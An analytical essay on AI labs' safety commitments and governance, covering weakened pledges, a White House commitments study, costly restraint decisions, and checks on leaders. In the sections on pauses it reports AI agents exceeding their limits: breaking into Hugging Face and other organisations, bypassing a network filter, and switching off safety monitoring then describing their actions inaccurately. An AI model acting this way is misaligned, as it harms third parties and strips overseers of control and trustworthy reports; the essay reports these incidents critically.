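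On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list of forbidden uses. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that shared their values should work together to support national security. The new principles promised human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. These commitments are worth having, but they don't rule out any particular product. An employee who objects to a weapons project can no longer point to a list that forbids weapons, and has to argue that the project lacks enough oversight.

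Google openly revised this pledge too. It had something to gain, since in 2022 it was one of four companies that won a share of Pentagon cloud contracts worth up to 9 billion dollars in total. But Google was already one of the richest companies in the world when it made the pledge, and military sales are a small part of its revenue. Political changes probably mattered more. Russia had invaded Ukraine, competition with China had intensified, and Donald Trump had returned to office two weeks before the revision.

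Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. By 9 May 2024 it had given up that status, according to state records that CNBC reported in August 2025. The company had not announced the change. It raised $6 billion later that month, so money may have played a part, but the timing doesn't prove that. Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its public purpose during the same period.

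xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation so quietly that Marquis, a professor of management at Cambridge, still described it as one in July 2025. He cited the company's polluting data centre in Memphis and its chatbot that praised Hitler as evidence of how little the status achieved. His mistake strengthens his case, because even someone who studies these companies could not easily tell whether xAI still had a duty to balance a public purpose against profit. xAI's promise to do so is unfulfilled, since it dropped the duty without telling the public, though it had not separately promised to keep the status forever.

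### How companies did on their White House commitments

Any industry would look unreliable if people examined only the promises it had weakened, so a fairer test chooses a set of promises before anyone knows how they turned out and checks all of them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies this test to the commitments that the Biden administration obtained from AI companies. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September and Apple in July 2024, but xAI did not sign.

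The eight commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting publicly on their limitations. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions, using wording from the commitments. A company got a point if it had published enough evidence that it had done what the question described. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question, using what the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 per cent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

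The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff, a year after the first group.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. The companies averaged 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9 per cent, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.) They also did poorly on rewarding outsiders who find flaws, averaging 34 per cent. No company got the point for helping citizens understand the technology, and only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government.

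All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is unsurprising because doing so also advertises the models. The highest average score, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several companies got full marks because they made no models that generate either.

These figures measure what companies disclosed, which may differ a lot from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well and told nobody would score zero, and it might have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish this evidence.

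The method can also be too generous. OpenAI got the point for advancing AI safety research, even though its superalignment team had, by the accounts Kahn collected, gone without most of the computing power it was promised. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company had done something contradictory elsewhere. They used only what companies had released themselves and ignored leaks and journalism, so a broken promise that a company didn't admit would not lower its score. (OpenAI did lose a point on whether it empowered its trust and safety teams.)

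The study still found that the leading labs documented most of what they had promised, even though they faced no penalty for failing to. But most of these promises were to test, report or join something, and only a few could have delayed a product, so a company can do well on them and still abandon a promise that would stop a launch.

### Did growing stakes cause the changes?

The companies made most of these changes when they were worth far more than when they made the promises. This is weak evidence that money influenced them, because the whole industry was growing quickly and any change in those years would have followed growth. Better evidence would show that money affected a particular decision. New information, vague wording and changed politics could also explain the changes, and the table gives a rough judgement of how much each contributed.

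| Promise | Growing stakes | New information | Vague wording | Changed politics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap | Strong | Some | Some | Little |
| OpenAI's computing power | Some | Little | Strong | Little |
| OpenAI's safeguards | Some | Some | Some | Little |
| Anthropic's pause | Some | Some | Some | Strong |
| Google's weapons ban | Some | Little | Little | Strong |
| xAI's legal status | Possible | Unknown | Little | Unknown |

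The evidence that growing commercial stakes weakened a promise is strongest for OpenAI's profit cap. The cap limited what investors could earn while OpenAI wanted more of their money, and the company gave fundraising as a reason for its new structure. Investors' reported right to take back $26.6 billion shows the kind of pressure OpenAI was under, though that right concerned the nonprofit's control.

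If the labs had only been learning from experience, some of their revisions should have made it harder to release a model and others easier. Some did make it harder. In 2024, Anthropic added a danger threshold for models that could speed up AI research. But in 2026 it gave up a promise to stop and added promises to publish, including a risk report every three to six months and outside reviews in some circumstances. OpenAI's clause likewise lets the company lower its safeguards if it discloses that it has done so. Publishing a report takes staff time and may embarrass the company, but it costs far less than leaving a finished model unreleased for six months. One would expect this shift if the gain from breaking a promise had grown, as in the earlier model.

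The White House study offers some evidence to the contrary. Its six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which had some of the largest commercial stakes in AI. If large stakes simply made companies careless about promises, these six should have scored badly. But they also had more staff to write documents, and all six were among the first signatories, whose business the commitments fitted best. The comparison suggests that big companies are good at keeping promises that don't threaten their revenue, but it doesn't test whether they keep promises that do.

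New information excuses some changes better than others. Anthropic did learn that its tests could not settle whether a model was dangerous. But it also says it applied the stricter safeguards in doubtful cases, which is a sensible way to handle uncertainty and did not require dropping the pause. The ambiguity mattered because other companies and governments became harder to persuade to act, so this reason depends heavily on the other two. OpenAI's discovery that it had serious rivals was also new information, but it is hard to separate from the fear of losing business to them.

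Vague wording explains how companies got out of promises more than why they wanted to. The unclear wording of OpenAI's 20 per cent promise did not cause the company to deprive a research team of chips, but it let the company avoid admitting that it had fallen short. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments state a specific goal and what evidence would show that the company had reached it. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chip-hours each quarter, the team could have shown by the end of 2023 that the company was behind.

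Politics changed, and companies can't be blamed for all of that. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that by the time its models became very dangerous, governments would be ready to require the same safeguards of everyone. If governments had been ready, Anthropic would have had much less to lose by keeping its promise. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company said its announcement reflected "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. But the hope that governments would act was a poor basis for an unconditional promise, and Anthropic could have said in 2023 that its promise depended on them acting.

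Outsiders can also easily confuse the effects of competition and commercial stakes. A lab whose leaders cared nothing for money might still drop a promise because they feared that a reckless rival would get ahead. Anthropic still promises to delay a dangerous model if it has a clear lead, which offers a way to tell the two motives apart. If it gets such a lead and waits, it probably dropped its broader promise out of fear of rivals. If it releases the model anyway, money will look like the better explanation. But Anthropic itself decides whether it is in the lead, and it has already warned that it often won't have enough information to know.

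## Cases where leaders held back at a cost

In 2026 the labs also turned down money and gave up time out of caution. These cases are the best evidence that their leaders mean what they say, and they deserve as much suspicion as the promises the companies weakened. As in the earlier example with probabilities, a sacrifice is stronger evidence of trustworthiness if an untrustworthy leader would have been less likely to make it, so outsiders learn most when a lab stops without being forced to.

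The table compares six decisions. In every case the company's own management could have reversed the decision without asking anyone outside.

| Decision | Main cost | Promised earlier? | What outsiders could check | Other possible motives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms | Government business | Yes, the limits already existed | The refusal and the reaction to it | Keeping staff and customers |
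| Anthropic withholds Mythos | Part of its lead | No | That the model was not on general sale | Blame for attacks, high running costs |
| OpenAI pauses training | Weeks of training | Partly | Very little | Legal exposure |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a newer model | Partly | Whether the model goes on sale | An unreliable product |
| Anthropic pauses some training | Weeks of some training | No | Very little | Legal exposure |
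| Anthropic delays its next model | At least six weeks | No | A statement in its prospectus | Publicity |

### The Pentagon's demand

In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no person involved. Amodei refused to lift either limit, which put a contract worth up to 200 million dollars at risk. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

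The contract was small for Anthropic. Even the full 200 million dollars would have been less than 1 per cent of the roughly 35 billion the company took in during the year to September 2026, based on figures in its prospectus. The label was the bigger danger, because nobody could know in advance how many other customers Anthropic would lose over it.

Outsiders can confirm this decision more easily than the other five, because the other party was the government, which had a strong reason to contradict Anthropic if its account were false. Anthropic also kept limits it had set before the dispute, though it could have called them outdated. It had other reasons to refuse, since giving way might have driven away employees and customers who had chosen it for its principles. But a leader interested only in revenue would probably have looked for a compromise, especially since Altman, by Marantz's account,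 was negotiating for the same contract.

The refusal is weaker evidence of how Anthropic treats dangers from its own products, because it had to turn down one customer and could keep selling the same models to everyone else. People who think elected governments should decide how to use military technology may not count the refusal in Anthropic's favour.

### Mythos and earlier delays

Anthropic kept Mythos from general release because the model was so good at hacking. In October Amodei wrote on X that the company had held it back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a newsletter otherwise scornful of Anthropic's caution. When Anthropic announced the model, it said its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it to withhold the release.

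Outsiders could see that Mythos was not on general sale, but only Anthropic knew how far ahead it was, so Amodei's estimate of the loss is an interested party's guess. Anthropic also gained some goodwill by letting selected organisations use the model to find and fix software flaws. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of chips might have started with a few customers anyway. If criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals in its first week, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws. A selfish leader could have foreseen that too, though I doubt many would have waited four months.

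Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had similarly delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, when the company was small, because it was unsure how safe the model was. The delay may have hurt Anthropic commercially, since OpenAI's ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the meantime. But Anthropic had few customers to disappoint then, and no public shareholders.

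Some of a company's restraint is forced on it. According to Inc. Russia, the American government imposed export restrictions on Anthropic in June over possible vulnerabilities in another model, Fable, and the company then temporarily closed access to it. Counting the closure as voluntary caution would credit Amodei with a decision the government had prompted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a list of costly choices Amodei compiled in October, including the Mythos delay and the clash with the Pentagon. He thinks that Anthropic does sometimes accept real costs, but that circumstances forced some of the choices on the list. Amodei also chose what to include, and the list would leave out occasions when Anthropic could have held back but didn't.

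### Pausing after accidents

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (18 August 2026). The company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. It then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its additional safeguards,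 so the company both set the condition for resuming and judged whether it had met it.

A few days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI's framework already required strong safeguards for its most dangerous models, in some cases during development as well as before release, so these decisions partly kept an existing promise. OpenAI was right to keep it, but an untrustworthy leader would also have had strong reasons to make the same decisions. The company's agents had just broken into another firm's systems, and a second break-in during the same training would have looked reckless in court. California did sue in November. The pauses would be better evidence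 of Altman's intentions if they had come before anything went wrong.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra looks like a somewhat better case, because OpenAI acted on its own tests and gave up sales of a newer model. But the decision also made commercial sense, since few businesses want an agent that goes beyond its instructions, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell them.

It is unclear how long the September pause lasted. OpenAI later disclosed two accidents from October, according to Huxiu's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026). GPT-6.1 Sol, a related model, and GPT-6 Astra were helping to repair computer systems when they wrongly switched off safety alerts and monitoring, then described their actions inaccurately. Either the pause had ended by then or it had never covered this kind of work. The accidents suggest that OpenAI's new safeguards were still incomplete, though the company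 deserves credit for disclosing them.

Anthropic had accidents too. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, said that the company had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. No specific promise required either step. Stopping the tests was close to the least Anthropic could do after they had harmed other organisations, but pausing the training went further. Anthropic has not said what the pause cost, and METR did not yet have staff inside the company who could have confirmed it.

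### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's latest pause is unusual because no accident came before it. On 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading, Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that Amodei denied that a security incident, or a credible fear of one, had caused it.

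Anthropic postponed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January 2027 and may postpone it again, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company wants to protect its model weights better and improve alignment (getting a model to behave as its developers intend). It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run models, and is moving more than a hundred others. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* adds that Anthropic has found over 18,000 problems in its internal systems so far. That makes the stated reason believable, but it also means the company had been training valuable models on systems with many flaws.

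Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up 46 per cent of a three-month lead (about 13 weeks). The actual loss is probably less than that. Smaller research projects continue and engineers can prepare during the wait, so the model may well finish less than six weeks late. The lab can also use the chips to serve paying customers in the meantime.

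The newsletter Tech Trenches asks how outsiders would know that the delay happened. None of them saw the original November date, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough to start. The newsletter also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. These complaints are fair, but Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model by more than a month. This is useful evidence that some delay probably did happen, because false statements in a prospectus can bring heavy penalties.

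The prospectus also counts against the idea that Anthropic invented the delay to look good. It listed the delay among the risks to investors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to competitors. A month later, the essay presented the delay as leadership, and Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning. Tech Trenches admits that it can't tell how much of the rise the essay caused, because index funds had to buy the stock that day. But if investors do come to reward visible caution, the public will learn less from a delay.

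Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security research may go ahead, so Anthropic has to decide which projects count as safety. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days. That is more than four times as long as the wait he has imposed on his own company, which gives a rough idea of how far he will go alone.

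### Whether careful companies can change the others

Amodei's answer to the cost of acting alone is that trustworthy companies can leave the rest little choice but to follow, as he told Chang in June. In Mint's fuller quotation, he says some people don't do the right thing on their own, but once most of the industry does, "there's not much they can do". He also named Hassabis as someone outside Anthropic whom he trusts, and said their companies swap safety ideas all the time.

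Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that after a few have done so, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists can have a similar effect. He calls this pressure a "race to the top". It works best for the company in front, but he admits that being in front also speeds up the whole field.

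Some evidence supports his view. Altman matched his pledge on embedded evaluators almost immediately, though OpenAI's pilot is narrower. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long and mostly critical essay, CA23 (2026) accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

A "race to the top", in which labs compete to adopt better practices, can move too slowly or settle on standards that are too low. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its own practices are badly inadequate. He adds that job candidates who want to fit in may exaggerate how much they care about a practice. CA23 thinks Anthropic hopes to reach the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to do safety research. CA23 expects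 that lead to be less than a month. If so, a company that paused for six weeks at that point would be behind by the time the pause ended.

Altman's remark in October is a harder test, because OpenAI is one of the companies that Anthropic's example is supposed to change. Huxiu says that The Information reported the remark on 19 October, citing two people who knew about an internal meeting. Altman had described three ways to control superintelligence:

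- an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear programmes
- a merger of the main labs
- a single company that gets far enough ahead to stop everyone else

He preferred the first and opposed the third. He also reportedly said that OpenAI could not let its rivals gain on it for now. This is a paraphrase from unnamed people, so the exact wording is not strong evidence.

A month earlier, by contrast, Altman wanted OpenAI to be willing to pause, slow down or withhold its most powerful systems until it could make a convincing case that they were safe, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that he had also told staff OpenAI might slow down and that he hoped others would follow. It adds that antitrust law could hinder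 an agreement among competitors.

These statements are compatible if Altman is willing to stop when OpenAI's own models look dangerous but unwilling to fall behind while everyone negotiates. However, OpenAI itself judges how dangerous its models look, and it will be most tempted to judge them safe when a rival is ahead.

The remark also shows which practices are likely to spread. Suppose that Anthropic is 13 weeks ahead of OpenAI and delays its next model by six. If OpenAI does the same, it stays 13 weeks behind. If it carries on, the gap shrinks to seven. Under the race to the top, OpenAI would wait only if it stood to lose recruits and goodwill worth more than those six weeks by carrying on. Inviting evaluators in would set OpenAI back much less, so it could follow Anthropic there and still refuse to slow down. Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI would carry on and narrow the gap, although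 Anthropic announced its delay too recently for anyone to know. Musk endorsed Amodei's call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

### Asking for rules that would bind everyone

Amodei (2026) doesn't claim that good examples are enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that Part 2 follows, he argues that labs must slow how fast they make models more capable, because AI has started to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The Hugging Face break-in also showed him what a badly aligned group of agents would do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions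 of dollars in damage.

He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are much more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps: labs take in embedded evaluators, then companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone.

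Part 2 proposes a law for companies at or near the frontier. As Mynavi News summarises it, they would have to assess risks before training a new model, using it internally or releasing it. The authorities could block any of these steps. Amodei says, in the wording Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He seems to mean it personally as well. He told CNN he was uneasy about a few private companies holding this technology, which "belongs to all of us", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper*.

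Chief executives rarely ask for a law that would let officials stop their own company's main work, but one who does risks little while the law is unlikely to pass. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown in September and that China's state-run Global Times called the idea an attempt to shut China out. Punto Informatico thinks the new Democratic majority in Congress improves the odds of a law, but Trump can still veto it. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for people to control, as saying that blog posts are nice but laws are better.

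The rules could also suit Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He is willing to grant that the concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy rules would stifle new competitors. A law limited to the frontier would spare most small companies, but a newcomer would have to meet all its requirements as soon as it caught up. A rule that slows every lab equally also keeps the leader ahead, so the request would be more convincing from a company in third place.

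A leaked draft gives a better idea of what Anthropic would accept. By October the company had shown a few congressional offices a bill that would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it clearly better than no bill. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's earlier proposals into legal language, left out some things it wanted, and came too early to include the new ideas about pacing. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, since people normally assume that a company is asking for what is in the draft it circulates.

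Six weeks later, Part 2 said that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard and that states should be free to go further. It also said that obeying the law should not shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both points. Anthropic may have changed its position because of the criticism, or Amodei may have wanted this all along. The next draft from Anthropic's lobbyists should help show which.

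Some critics think even the public proposals fall short of what Amodei says he believes. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would build it worse has an even greater duty to do everything possible to change that situation. So8res also accuses Amodei of dodging when CNN asked whether he believed AI could kill everyone. According to So8res, Amodei replied that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned with that warning, was not mainly worried about Anthropic, and Coxon almost immediately denied this. International Business Times considered Amodei's answer candid, and quotes him as agreeing with Coxon "much more than I disagree".

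### Larger stakes and later leaders

The Pentagon refusal and the Mythos delay are hard to explain if Amodei cares only about revenue, because he could have avoided both and neither looked like the profitable choice at the time. They should improve an outsider's opinion of his intentions, and the six-week delay should improve it a little more. OpenAI's decisions are weaker evidence of Altman's intentions because they followed accidents or involved a product that did not work properly. But they show that OpenAI will sometimes stop when its own tests go badly, which a completely reckless company would not do.

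None of this shows what either man would do with more to lose. Anthropic gave up part of a lead but later sold shares at one of the highest valuations in history. OpenAI shelved one model while it sold another. No lab has yet held back when that would have meant permanently losing its place at the frontier, and Altman's remark suggests that this is the loss OpenAI is least willing to accept.

The decisions also do very little to bind a successor. A new chief executive at Anthropic could accept the Pentagon's terms, drop the 14-day wait and start the next training run early without breaking any law. According to Huxiu, Anthropic plans to write a policy on the speed of AI development by 15 January 2027. If management can rewrite that policy alone, it won't bind a successor to Amodei who wants to change it.

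## What can go wrong with binding checks

A policy that Anthropic's management could not rewrite alone would bind a reckless successor to Amodei, but also a sensible one who had good reasons to change it. Binding checks have drawbacks like this even when they work as planned, and some have gone badly wrong.

### Guardians who defeat their own purpose

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) examine what they call self-appointed mission guardians, who choose their own successors and can override a company's investors for the sake of a mission that conflicts with profit. They agree with the usual criticism that guardians may give in to investors, founders and staff, but argue that guardians may also go too far, because investors can't replace them and their pay doesn't reward them for serving the mission well. This can lead to "double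 trouble", where guardians hurt investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted.

By one count, only Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic have combined investors with guardians like this. When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to a special board that would protect the brand and its progressive social mission. Unilever filled two of the eleven seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could remove one of them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finance and operations.

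The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, and the board may have done some good. The directors say they objected to closing a Vermont factory in 2008, and that Unilever then kept it open. But in July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew the licence of the businessman who made and sold its ice cream in Israel. The directors wanted to end sales in the territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. Israeli law forbids companies to discriminate between customers by location, so he could hardly stop selling there and continue elsewhere.

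At least half a dozen American states ordered their pension funds to sell their Unilever investments. The licensee sued over the directors' attempt to stop his sales, and in June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him permanent rights to the business, under Hebrew and Arabic versions of the name.

Fried and Reiter interpret Altman's firing in much the same way. The dismissal nearly wiped out OpenAI's investors, and after it failed, safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competing companies. They argue that OpenAI may well have become less safe as a result, though they accept that the directors may have had other reasons for firing him.

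It is hard to tell how much damage the announcement did. Unilever lost almost 10 billion dollars in market value around that time, but it also published disappointing results then, and the paper's own footnotes include a headline blaming rising commodity prices. The directors also had some success. They later got Unilever to promise 5 million dollars for human rights groups and regular purchases from Palestinian almond farmers, though the two sides were soon fighting over that money too. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

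The bigger problem is that there are only two cases. Ben & Jerry's had guardians for 21 years before its crisis, and OpenAI had them for a little under five. Together that makes two crises in about 26 years. If crises happen at random at a steady rate, this record fits anything from one every four years to one every hundred. The record also leaves out quiet successes, such as a bad plan that managers drop because they expect the guardians to object. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians will always cause harm, and they say they don't know whether OpenAI's are good for society. Their firmest advice is that investors should see such companies as risky.

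I think the two crises also support the lesson that the guardians were too weak. In both cases they could start a fight but lacked the power to win it. Unilever found a way around the Ben & Jerry's board, and OpenAI's staff and main investor brought Altman back. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* takes Altman's return as a sign that OpenAI may already have drifted far from its original commitments, despite its unusual structure.

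To reduce the risk, Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They concede that this would make guardians less able to pursue their mission. Guardians who know they can be dismissed will probably avoid a disaster like Unilever's, but they will also hesitate to stop a profitable release. At Anthropic, the founders and employees now seem to hold this power instead of outside investors, so it may protect the leaders more than the shareholders.

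According to the paper, OpenAI's board is unlikely to intervene again soon as it did in 2023. OpenAI presumably chose the new directors because it expected them to behave differently, its rivals have caught up, and engineers could take an abandoned project to another company. If this is right, the structure that led the board to intervene too much may no longer lead it to intervene enough.

### Whether distrust makes people behave worse

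Hume advised people designing governments to assume that everyone is a knave. The economist Bruno Frey thinks that following this advice can create knaves. In *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997), he argues that laws built on distrust may destroy the good will that citizens and politicians feel towards the state. People who once behaved well because they thought it was right may come to do only what the law demands. Frey still thinks a constitution must be strict enough to deter exploitation, but that it must also convey a basic trust in people.

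When six day-care centres in Haifa started fining parents who collected their children late, lateness roughly doubled, apparently because parents came to see the fine as a price for extra childcare. Similarly, leaders who once felt ashamed of breaking their lab's safety policy might come to see a million-dollar penalty as a business expense.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran the standard laboratory test of this idea in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. They paired people as principals and agents. The agent started with 120 points and the principal with none, and the principal received two points for every point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose an amount, the principal could either leave the choice open or set a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions. A selfish agent would give nothing if left free and exactly the minimum if controlled, so a principal always earns more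 by controlling a selfish agent.

Most agents, however, gave less when the principal controlled them. With a minimum of 10, they gave an average of 23 points if left free and 17.5 if controlled, so the principal lost 11 points by controlling them. With a minimum of 5, the average fell from about 25 to 12. With a minimum of 20, the loss almost disappeared, because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost generosity. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they took control as a sign of distrust.

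Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner ran the two weaker versions four more times and mostly found smaller losses, usually too small to make control a mistake. Other experimenters reproduced the effect, but in one of their experiments it disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. Frey argues in a survey he co-wrote that there is compelling evidence for crowding out from many countries and areas of life, and that it can outweigh the ordinary effect of an incentive. He is not a neutral judge of his own theory, but the survey covers field studies as well as laboratory games.

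The strength of enforcement seems to matter too. Bohnet, Frey and Steffen Huck found that people kept contracts when enforcement was weak or strong, but not when it was in between. Medium enforcement crowded out trustworthiness but was too weak to replace it.

A penalty can backfire if it weakens a chief executive's own desire to keep her promise. In the earlier model, she keeps it as long as *m + p·s ≥ g*. Suppose *m*, the value she places on keeping it, starts at 2 billion dollars. A new law adds an expected penalty, *p·s*, of 0.5 billion, but she resents the law so much that *m* falls to 1 billion. The left side drops from 2 billion to 1.5 billion, so she is more likely to break the promise. With an expected penalty of 3 billion, the left side would rise to 4 billion despite her resentment.

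The same arithmetic limits how much Frey's argument can show about large labs. If the leader's gain from breaking the promise, *g*, is 20 billion, her good will, worth 2 billion, would not have stopped her even without the law, and the law can destroy at most that 2 billion. Crowding out matters most for leaders with strong good will and for decisions with modest commercial stakes. It also matters for laws with small penalties, such as California's.

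A chief executive bound by law is also in a different position from an agent in a transfer game, who learns that one particular person has chosen not to trust him. A law that covers every frontier lab doesn't single anyone out, and Amodei and Altman have both asked for outside rules, so they can't easily call such rules an insult.

The experiment also measures average generosity, whereas with dangerous models the worst behaviour matters more. Suppose two agents give 0 and 46 points when left free, and a minimum of 10 moves them to 10 and 25. The average falls from 23 to 17.5, as it did in the experiment, but both agents now give at least 10. If points stood for safety work and a lab that did none might cause a catastrophe, the public would be better off with the minimum. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) acknowledge that one of the two usual arguments for strict constitutions is similar. It holds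 that harm grows disproportionately as behaviour gets worse, so designers should prepare for the worst case. They reply that this argument ignores crowding out. Their reply is strong where a society depends on millions of people paying their taxes honestly, but weaker where one bad decision could cause a catastrophe.

Ordinary employees' good will may be easier to lose than a chief executive's. Labs learn about many problems because an engineer mentions something odd that no form covers. If every such remark could become evidence in a lawsuit, company lawyers might tell engineers to report only what the law requires. Protecting people who report problems early would help, as would lighter penalties for companies that disclose their own mistakes.

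Leaders' good will has sometimes achieved what formal structure did not. A legal analysis on LexBlog compares how OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with the Pentagon in February 2026. OpenAI did not visibly resist, while Anthropic refused despite having a less elaborate structure for protecting its mission. The analysis attributes the difference to the leaders' conviction. This is a good argument against expecting too much from corporate charters, though a comparison of two companies can't rule out other explanations. Frey's argument would also require evidence that tighter checks would have weakened Amodei's resolve, which the comparison doesn't provide.

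*In defense of knavish constitutions*, an article in the journal Public Choice, answers Frey by arguing that politics itself turns people into knaves, whatever the constitution assumes about them, and that constitutions with guardrails cultivate virtue better than those without. Running a frontier lab may be similar. Investors and rivals put pressure on a chief executive's good will every day, and a rule she can't waive makes it easier for her to refuse to cut corners.

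### Cases that nobody foresaw

Even a rule that everyone accepts can be the wrong rule. Suppose that in 2023 a lab had bound itself to let an outside biologist test every model before release. It could have followed that rule and still had an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, which involved hacking and happened during training and testing. A rule can also block something useful. A lab that had to wait 90 days before releasing any new model might have to hold back one that could repair a flaw in hospital software that criminals were already exploiting.

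Economists call an agreement incomplete when it doesn't settle what should happen in every situation. The parties may fail to foresee a situation, be unable to describe it precisely, or be unable to prove to a court that it has arisen. Someone has to decide in the cases the agreement leaves open. In the 1980s Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, later joined by John Moore, developed a theory of the right to make these decisions, which they called residual control. When a baker rents a van, the rental agreement lists what the baker may do with it, and the owner decides everything else. This right is worth more when surprises happen more often.

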